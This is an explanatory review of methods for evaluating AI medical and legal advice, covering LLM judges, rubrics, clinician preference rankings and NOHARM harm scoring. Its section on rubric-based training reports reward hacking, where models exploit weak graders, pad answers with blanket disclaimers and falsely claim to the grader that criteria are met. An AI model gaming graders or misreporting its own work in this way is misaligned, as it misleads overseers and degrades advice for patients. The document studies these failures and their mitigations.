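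$$\text{rank bias}=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from its own author}.$$

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding who wrote each answer didn't reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with them shown on the same questions. The judges' rubric of five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, didn't help either, since the bias was 1.26 places without it.

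Hiding names is therefore a poor safeguard. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or to the kind of content they would include themselves. If so, some of the "bias" could be a consistent view of what makes a good answer, and that view might be right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review, which could help settle this. Length mattered about as much as authorship. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, though longer answers may also have been better.

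However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, compared the failure rates that three graders gave to different models and found no strong preference for models from the graders' own families. Grading clear safety failures may depend less on taste than ranking eight competent answers does.

A panel of graders from different companies reduces the problem. In Pombal and colleagues' tests with checkable writing instructions, a majority vote of graders from five model families was at least as accurate as each member and less biased, but some bias remained. Dropping criteria on which the graders often disagreed also helped. An evaluator comparing models from different companies could exclude each model's own family from grading it.

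### One company's benchmark, grader and model

OpenAI created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and its models often score near the top. The *Peer Review File* for a study comparing general chatbots with specialised clinical tools records a reviewer's concern about this overlap. In the study's first version, GPT-4.1 was the only HealthBench grader and GPT-5 was among the best performers. The reviewer argued that this could favour OpenAI's models even without cheating, because the same company's ideas about tone, caution and good communication had shaped the benchmark, the grader and the models. Another reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench when developing later models, but offered no direct evidence.

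The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also collected 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private chatbot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, so no model could have trained on them. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models again beat the clinical tools, with averages of 3.52 to 3.62 against 3.17 and 3.24. Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT, but the difference was not significant.

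The main finding therefore didn't depend on OpenAI's involvement. The reviewer still wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement. That seems right for any comparison that includes an OpenAI model, because OpenAI commissioned the criteria, even if a mixed panel applies them. However, the physicians' agreement on individual answers was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20), although their scores rarely differed by more than one point.

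### Should criteria come from guidelines?

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it receives. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticize HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions when stronger clinical evidence exists. They argue that this can build regional habits and personal quirks into the score, and that the problem is worse for low- and middle-income countries. For example, a physician might reward a reply for recommending a scan that few local hospitals can provide. Zheng and colleagues point out that HealthBench doesn't cover China's guidelines.

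One reply is that guidelines can't supply most of the criteria. A guideline may specify which painkiller suits a patient with kidney disease, but it rarely covers whether a chatbot should ask a question before answering or how much detail a frightened person needs. Guideline panels also rely on judgement, particularly when they make conditional recommendations.

In the disagreement analysis, the choice of criterion explains so little of the disagreement between physicians that replacing opinions with guidelines probably wouldn't make graders much more consistent. This is another partial reply, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because physicians with similar training can agree completely on advice that is out of date or wrong for another country, and no measure of agreement would reveal the error.

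Physicians could combine the two approaches by attaching a dated guideline to each criterion about treatment and using their own judgement for the rest. Evaluators would then know which criteria to revise when a guideline changes, and could substitute a local guideline where one exists.

### Can models write the rubrics?

Because expert rubrics are expensive, many researchers have asked language models to write rubrics instead. They usually check whether a model's criteria resemble an expert's, or whether the two rubrics rank answers similarly. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, used a more direct test: they edited an answer to satisfy one rubric and checked whether its score on the other also rose.

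They took 105 HealthBench questions, leaving out the hard set, and had three models write a rubric for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then revised each answer to meet every criterion in the model-written rubric with as few changes as possible. The measure of success was

$$\frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit}-\text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria unmet before}}.$$

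Answers revised to meet criteria written by Claude Opus 5 also met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. Revisions based on rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B produced no significant gain. But when GPT-5.6 Terra revised its answers to fail the model-written criteria, they stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

Model-written rubrics therefore seem useful for noticing that a chatbot has become worse, for example after an update, but poor as a guide to improving it. Model-written and expert-written rubrics both include the obvious points, which a good answer already covers. The remaining points are less predictable. When GPT-5.6 Terra revised answers to meet one unmet model-written criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the fixes satisfied no additional expert criterion.

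Deliberately making an answer fail a whole rubric makes it bad overall, so almost any sensible rubric would give it a lower score. The test also treats the physician's list as the standard, although a model may sometimes add a good point that the physician forgot.

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) keeps human-written criteria but aims to remove the grader. A language model turns each criterion into a short computer program, which can score any number of answers. If a question mentions a penicillin allergy, for instance, the program can add points for recommending other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning. Anyone can inspect the rules, and the same answer always gets the same score.

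On HealthBench, the best programs picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A small language model applying the written criteria did about the same (52%), but the programs ran about 155 times as fast. GPT-5.5 picked the better answer 64% of the time without any rubric.

Part of the trouble is that the test treats a physician's reply as always better than one that a model wrote to fit another question's rubric. When Skalnes and colleagues examined pairs of this kind, the physician's reply scored higher on HealthBench's own expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. *ExecRubrics* also used general criteria for the whole benchmark, not the detailed lists that physicians wrote for each conversation. The programs did much better at judging argument quality, where the best reached 91%. Fixed rules are also easy to exploit, because a model can learn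 which words earn points.

### Models that write criteria as they learn

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves, because it eventually stops separating good answers from better ones.

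*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both answers and criteria. For each question, the model writes eight answers and then four sets of new criteria based on the differences between them. A frozen copy of the original model discards criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported, and a separate grader applies the rest. Training rewards the model for criteria that pass the check, distinguish between the answers and broadly agree with the other sets. Up to ten of the new criteria are kept for the next time the question comes up.

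Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 3,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others. A Claude model graded the answers.

| Source of the training criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 34.2 |
| Fixed, written by a model | 38.9 |
| Fixed, written by physicians | 41.8 |
| Written by a model, with new ones from GPT-4.1 | 42.3 |
| EvoRubric, starting from physicians' criteria | 44.6 |
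| EvoRubric, starting from a model's criteria | 45.1 |

All the rubrics helped, and updating them helped more than starting with physicians' criteria. These gains are consistent with Skalnes and colleagues' results, because an 8-billion-parameter model still misses many obvious points that it can learn from a model-written rubric, while GPT-5.6 Terra already covers most of them.

The frozen checker kept out many invalid criteria. Three annotators reviewed the final criteria for 20 medical questions and judged 5% invalid, compared with 39% when Guan and colleagues removed the checker. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, people preferred EvoRubric's answers overall in 48% of cases and those of the version with GPT-4.1's criteria in 38%. With so few questions, the lead could be due to chance. EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in relevance and brevity, and its training penalised overlong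 answers.

### How training on rubrics goes wrong

A model in training will also exploit a grader's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with two graders. GPT-4o mini, the weaker grader, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger one, agreed on 92%. The panel was not used in training, so the researchers could use it to check whether the gains were real.

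The three panel members checked the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy, according to its grader. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Scores on HealthBench, which neither grader had used for training, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even as its training score kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

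The graders made three kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Suppose the criterion is "advises against ibuprofen and explains that it can harm the kidneys". A grader might accept an answer that gives the advice without the explanation, treat the kidney risk as implied, or accept a general remark about side effects instead. Splitting the criterion into two would prevent the first mistake and make the others easier to spot.

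More accurate grading didn't ensure better answers overall. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

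The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% concerned accuracy or things to avoid, so a model loses few points for adding wrong or irrelevant material. The answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims, which a claim-level factuality score could help detect. HealthBench puts less of its weight on inclusion (76.1%), but it also tends to reward adding material, and OpenAI's length adjustment only partly corrects this.

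Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and models rather than people judged overall quality. They also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. Still, the same panel gave the opposite verdict when it judged without the rubrics, which is strong evidence that the rubrics left out something important.

Padding can even make an answer look safer than it is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. In the back-pain example, the disclaimer would earn points even if the answer missed that ibuprofen was dangerous for this person.

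Some models learn to make false claims to the grader about their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly asserted that its answer met the rubric when the explanation the rubric asked for was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight of its answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The model could then learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, because all eight answers scored the same. To keep bare claims of success from earning marks, the researchers make the grader quote the passage that satisfies each content criterion.

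Developers can also detect when training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, collected the answers it wrote, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. Its correlations with the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weak grader, it peaked midway, when the grader's own scores gave no reason to stop.

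*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the training by leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step. Because the model can't predict which criteria will count, it gains less from following a fixed template. But neither dropout nor requiring quotations can penalise a fault that no criterion covers, so a long, unfocused answer could still get full marks.

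## What do experts' choices between two answers reveal?

With a rubric, an expert has to list what a good answer needs before grading begins. In a pairwise comparison, the expert reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A doctor comparing the two answers about back pain would choose B, which advises against ibuprofen, without deciding how many points that advice deserves. But the choice wouldn't show why the doctor preferred B, or whether B was good or just less dangerous than A.

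### From choices to scores

Researchers usually combine many such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system a single strength score. If system $i$ has strength $\gamma_i$, a positive number, then the probability that an expert prefers its answer to system $j$'s is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the experts' actual choices most probable.

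Suppose that chatbot X beats Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, Y beats Z in 75 of 100, and nobody compares X with Z. If Z has a strength of 1, then Y needs a strength of 3, because 3/(3+1) = 0.75. X needs 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5+3) = 0.60. The model can now predict the missing result:

$$P(X\succ Z)=\frac{4.5}{4.5+1}\approx 0.82.$$

This lets researchers rank a dozen systems without comparing every pair equally often. But it assumes that one number can describe each system. If X beats Y because it is clearer, and Y beats Z because it is safer, experts might choose between X and Z for some third reason, and X might win only half the time.

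The strengths are also only relative. Doubling all three doesn't change the predictions, so no score means "safe" or "good enough". If X, Y and Z all recommended ibuprofen to the patient with kidney disease, one of them would still rank first.

Experts sometimes can't choose, and the basic formula has no place for ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the model to rank arguments, points to several extensions that allow them. Many studies also report the logarithm of the strength, $\beta_i=\ln\gamma_i$, which can be negative. The probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

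$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

### Experts and crowd workers choose for different reasons

Early studies of long answers mostly used crowd workers, who rarely knew the subject, to choose the better answer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts from seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

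Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowd workers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that searched the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and six of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowd workers weren't required to explain their choices, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

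One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose the answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over the one that gave a single theory, but added that both left out a third major cause, genetics. An expert can therefore notice an omission that a claim-level factuality score wouldn't capture, but a researcher can learn of it only from the expert's written explanation, not from the choice.

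The experts often disagreed. In the fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts giving different weight to qualities that conflict, such as completeness and brevity, and argue that a single judgement of overall quality isn't very meaningful.

None of the 12 automatic metrics they tested reliably predicted which answer people would prefer. The best metric for predicting experts' choices, a version of GPT-3 trained on earlier human preferences, was right 69% of the time. Always picking the longer answer was right 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other on 80% of pairs.

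QAFactEval, a metric that checks a text against source documents, matched people's judgment of which answer was more factual 69% of the time. It matched their overall preference only 50% of the time when one answer was human-written, and 54% when models had written both. Knowing which answer had better factual support was therefore almost no help in predicting which one people would choose.

*LFQA-E* (2024), a later benchmark, objects that Xu and colleagues gave their experts no reference answers or clear criteria, which may make the test unfair to the metrics. The objection is reasonable for factual questions, but advice often has no single reference answer. Newer metrics have similar problems. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that answer style, answer length and question type could all bias automatic scores, although judging finer details separately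 helped with some metrics.

A language model's choices may not match experts' preferences either. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), lay people agreed with a model's choices 80% of the time on questions about diet and mental health, significantly more often than specialists did. Telling the model to act as an expert brought its choices closer to the specialists', and today's models may match specialists better.

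### Who prefers AI legal advice?

Lay people can't easily check legal advice, so they might prefer confident writing to sound law. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed members of the British public advice on 18 legal problems, half of it from ChatGPT-4o and half from lawyers. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9. When they didn't know who had written the advice, they gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, the gap was smaller, 7.08 against 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally.

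In one case, a council had told a homeowner they couldn't build a metal fence in their chosen colour, and ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that rules on material and colour might apply only in places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. Schneiders and colleagues measured confidence rather than correctness, so their results don't show how often people preferred the worse advice.

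Experts can prefer AI answers too. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 law professors compared AI answers to contract law questions with answers written by other professors. Without knowing the source of either answer, they chose the AI one 75% of the time. They also flagged 12% of the professors' answers as likely to harm students' learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't simply choosing longer answers.

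Laypeople's preference for AI advice therefore doesn't prove that they have been fooled. However, the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the professors judged explanations for students, who don't have to act on them. An explanation of contract law can be excellent without addressing whether a particular client should sue.

### Are comparisons better than rubrics?

Testing whether comparisons or rubrics measure quality better is hard because each method defines quality in its own way. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by deliberately creating answers of different quality. They gave 30 tasks typical of a large law firm to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 lawyers judged the results, using comparisons for some tasks and rubrics written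 by legal experts for others.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For the rubrics, the first row counts a tied score as half.)

The correlation of 0.91 is consistent with the much less impressive 66.9%. Each task had about 17 judgements for each pair of quality levels. If 17 lawyers each have a two-in-three chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 90% of the time. Pairwise comparison can therefore rank systems well even when individual choices are unreliable. Here, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time.

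The better answers also tended to be longer. To separate the effects of quality and length, the researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 more comparisons and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the higher-quality answers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to the whole dataset, removing it would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' result, which length may also have affected. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal work often needs more words to cover exceptions.

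The experiment doesn't show that rubrics are poor at judging advice, either. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Claude's "intermediate" answers may have covered most of the same points as its "excellent" ones, with less depth and nuance. If so, the two would score about the same on a rubric that checks for particular points. But grading with such a rubric could still reveal a missed deadline that a lawyer comparing two polished memos might overlook.

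### What clinicians asked and why they chose

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' choices between answers to questions they wanted answered. On its website, a clinician types a question, reads answers from two randomly selected models, and prefers one, declares a tie or rejects both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences across 12 models. If the preferences were spread evenly, each of the 66 possible pairs of models would have only about 24, so many differences in the ranking are uncertain. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o ranked highest, but newer models have since overtaken them.

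Only about a third of the clinicians' questions asked for medical knowledge or evidence, which is what most medical benchmarks test. Another third were about treatment and guidelines, such as which oral antibiotics to prescribe when a patient with pneumonia leaves hospital. About a fifth described a case that needed a diagnosis, and the rest included requests for help with paperwork or with explaining a condition to a patient. The clinicians therefore often wanted advice, which VeriScore would leave out.

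Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their choices. About a third cited depth and detail, about a fifth cited accuracy, and around a tenth cited references or up-to-date guidelines. The reasons varied with the task. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clarity and presentation.

These figures don't show that clinicians care more about depth than accuracy. If both answers are correct, even a clinician who cares most about accuracy will choose on other grounds. Clinicians also typed reasons for fewer than 10% of the choices, and those who did may not be typical.

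To test whether formatting had influenced the ranking, Wu and colleagues added five features to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between two answers on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that clinicians seem to give it, the probability becomes

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j+\sum_k w_k\Delta_k)}}.$$

The strengths $\beta$ are then adjusted for formatting. The ratings with and without this adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, so the five features don't explain why some models did much better than others. They did matter a little among the top models, where the adjustment moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third.

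Formatting also affected individual choices. Clinicians tended to favour answers with more bold text and fewer lists. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. However, length had no significant effect once the model included the other features. Adjusting for such features cannot remove the effect of a confident tone or a plausible but mistaken explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong but persuasive answers could win too often.

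This is a real concern because clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, whereas Xu and colleagues' experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Two answers of those median lengths contain about 1,300 words, which take most people around five minutes to read. Many clinicians must have skimmed, unless they read much of the text as the models were generating it. A reader who skims will notice that an answer is well organised but may miss a wrong dose in the ninth paragraph.

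### Do clinicians choose the safer answer?

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) compared preferences with safety ratings on MOOVE, a platform for clinicians to evaluate medical AI. More than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

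Part of their evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. For each quality, they calculated

$$\Delta=\text{rating of the chosen answer}-\text{rating of the rejected answer}.$$

The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the clinician chose the answer they had rated lower ($\Delta<0$). It ranged from 2.1% to 4.0%. The safety non-informativeness rate also counts comparisons in which the clinician rated both answers equally ($\Delta\le 0$). It ranged from 39.0% to 46.0%.

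| Quality | Chosen answer rated lower | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Almost all the "non-informative" choices were ties. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 of 58), and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. On this evidence, clinicians rarely prefer an answer they consider more dangerous.

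However, this agreement comes partly from the method, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything (the halo effect). A clinician who misses a dangerous interaction will prefer the answer and rate it as harmless. The low contradiction rates therefore show that clinicians are consistent, but not that they notice every danger.

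Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features predicted the choices. They used McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 if the features are no help and 1 if they predict every choice perfectly.

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer, or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 |
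| All of these | 0.731 |

They describe the second group as "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does. But completeness is hardly a surface feature of medical advice. An answer about back pain that omits the urgent warning signs is incomplete and, for some patients, unsafe. Moving completeness into the first group could easily reverse the small difference.

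The two groups also overlap a good deal. Alone, the safety ratings score 0.551 and the "surface" features 0.588, for a sum of 1.139, but together they reach only about 0.731. The difference, roughly 0.41, is explained variation that could belong to either group, because answers that clinicians rated as accurate and harmless also tended to be clear and complete. Beyond this overlap, the safety ratings explain about 0.14 and the "surface" features about 0.18.

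### Are the preferred models less safe?

Elhassan and colleagues' other main argument concerns whole models. They plot each model's preference rank against its rate of harmlessness failures and report a correlation of −0.61 in the figure's caption. This means that preferred models fail more often if the correlation uses the rank, where 1 is the most preferred, but less often if it uses the Bradley-Terry score.

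The paper's results table supports neither reading. Across its 12 models, the harmlessness failure rate has practically no correlation with preference rank (about 0.1) or Bradley-Terry score (about −0.06). Other figures in the paper also don't match the table. The paper reports overall harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, yet no model in the table has a rate above 18%.

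Even a consistent set of figures would be hard to interpret, because the models faced different questions. Only models that could read images had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and clinicians judged 90% of the answers in that category dangerous. A hard question raises a model's failure rate but doesn't necessarily lower its preference score, because the model's opponent has to answer the same question.

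A preference score can't replace a failure rate. The two most preferred models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had Bradley-Terry scores of 0.82 and 0.73, which means clinicians would be expected to choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. But clinicians rated 18.0% of GPT-OSS's answers as harmlessness failures, compared with 7.2% of Gemini's. The ECGs can't explain this gap because neither model had to interpret them, but the two models may have answered different written questions.

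Preference may also be less informative about the accuracy of long answers. The models' preference scores had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy among short answers, but 0.01 among long ones. Differences between the questions could also explain some of this gap. Still, the gap is consistent with evidence from JudgmentBench and MedArena that readers tend to choose longer answers, and errors are harder to spot in a long text.

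One overall score also hides differences between specialties. Even excluding the ECG questions, clinicians judged 38.2% of answers dangerous in pathology but only 0.5% in endocrinology. A hospital's pathologists and endocrinologists could reasonably choose different models, or the pathologists might decide not to use one.

### A ranking adjusted for safety

Elhassan and colleagues propose bringing safety into the ranking by reversing some of the choices. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the other answer as the winner. They report that refitting the Bradley-Terry model with these reversals moved several cautious models up and some persuasive but weaker ones down.

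Clinicians' choices contradicted their harmlessness ratings in 4.0% of comparisons and their accuracy ratings in 2.1%, so the adjustment reverses at most about 6% of the choices that have both ratings. That may be enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

More seriously, the adjustment reverses the wrong choices. Suppose a clinician prefers a clear answer with a harmlessness rating of +1 to a confusing one rated +2. Neither is unsafe, but the adjustment gives the win to the confusing answer. If both answers are dangerous and rated −2, the adjustment changes nothing, and one of them still wins. It also lets a trivial difference in accuracy outweigh any difference in clarity, even when the patient has to understand the advice to follow it.

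A simpler solution is to leave the preferences unchanged and publish each model's failure rate next to its preference score, using the same questions for every model. The platform could also report how often the winning answer was rated −1 or −2. A hospital choosing between GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would find their failure rates on the same questions, 18.0% and 7.2% respectively, far more useful than knowing which model ranked first.

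## How can the harm of a recommendation be measured?

Experts can list the actions that someone might recommend in a case and rate how much each would help or harm that patient, instead of comparing whole answers. An evaluator can then use these action-level ratings to score any answer by what it recommends and what it leaves out, so omissions count as errors just as harmful recommendations do.

### From surgery to chatbots

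The method, called the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, is older than language models. RAND, a US research institute, developed it with clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to combine published evidence with expert opinion. *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* (Brook, Chassin and colleagues, 1991) explains that evidence alone wasn't enough because trials often take place under ideal conditions, so doctors have to be careful about applying the results to ordinary patients. The researchers applied the method to six procedures, including colonoscopy and gallbladder removal.

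Panel members rate a procedure from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the benefits outweigh the harms, 3 or less means the reverse, and 4 to 6 is uncertain. Guidance from the University of Pennsylvania quotes the method's manual, which calls a procedure appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Panels usually rate twice and meet in between to discuss their differences, but they don't have to agree.

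### How NOHARM rates the options

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) uses this scale to test language models. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues took 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist about a patient. They changed incidental details to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants that include a detail, such as a past illness, that specialists judged irrelevant to the advice. A model should give the same recommendations for all 11 versions. The paper's 2026 revision replaced most of the results from the first version, published in December 2025.

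Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case, 17,278 in total. A physician merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They considered only medical harm to the patient.

| Rating | Meaning | Error in the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
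| 9 | Appropriate | Severe harm if left out | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate harm if left out | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild harm if left out | 1 |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild harm if recommended | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate harm if recommended | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe harm if recommended | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level. This is a sensible precaution because the reported agreement rate uses a loose definition of agreement. Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count any ratings within a three-point range as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same test qualify, although they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm from leaving it out. For 84% of actions, all three ratings were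 identical or only one differed, by a single point.

A language model then picks out the actions in each answer and matches them to the list, and a second model reviews the result. On 1,410 labels, this automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

### True facts and a missing test

NOHARM's main score is an F1 score in which dangerous errors count for more. Let $A$ be the appropriate actions in a case, $M$ the listed actions that the answer recommends, and $w_a$ the weight of action $a$. Then

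$$P=\frac{\sum_{a\in A\cap M}w_a}{\sum_{a\in M}w_a},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_{a\in A\cap M}w_a}{\sum_{a\in A}w_a},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An action that the answer gets partly right, such as the correct drug at a different dose, earns half credit.

Suppose a 62-year-old man has mild anaemia caused by a lack of iron. At his age, slow bleeding from a bowel cancer may be causing the lack of iron, so doctors normally examine the stomach and bowel with a camera. The ratings in this table are invented.

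| Action | Three ratings | Harm if the answer gets it wrong | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the stomach and bowel | 9, 9, 9 | Severe | 24 | No |
| Test for coeliac disease | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate | 8 | No |
| Start iron tablets | 8, 8, 8 | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
| Repeat the blood count in a month | 7, 7, 7 | Mild | 1 | Yes |
| Give a blood transfusion | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate | 8 | No |

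The answer explains that the body needs iron to make haemoglobin, that tea reduces iron absorption, and that iron tablets can cause constipation and dark stools. It recommends the tablets and a repeat blood count. Every fact is true and both recommendations are appropriate, so an evaluator using a claim-level factuality score would find nothing wrong, even after rewriting the advice as claims.

Under NOHARM's formula, the answer's precision is 9/9, but its recall is only 9/41 (0.22), so its F1 is 0.36. The answer also has one severe error. Adding the camera examination would raise recall to 33/41 and F1 to 0.89.

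The omission could do more damage because the rest of the advice works, as the tablets may correct the anaemia and so remove the reason to look for a bleed. Even the true remark about dark stools could be harmful, since dark stools are also a sign of bleeding.

Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models hardly changes if the weights change slightly, not because the weights measure how bad patients consider each level of harm. Individual scores are less stable, and the same answer would score 0.55 with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

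### How often do models make severe errors?

The revised paper covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. They made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In the first version, which tested 31 mostly older models, the highest rate was 22.2%.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. This "Do Nothing" baseline caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst model's rate was about a third lower, and the best model's was about 92% lower. Doing better than this baseline is a weak standard, however, because a primary care doctor who received no reply would still do something for the patient.

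Several of the clinical tools outscored the best general models. The comparison at NYU Langone found the opposite when physicians rated answers to clinicians' questions, but it used different questions and a different measure of quality.

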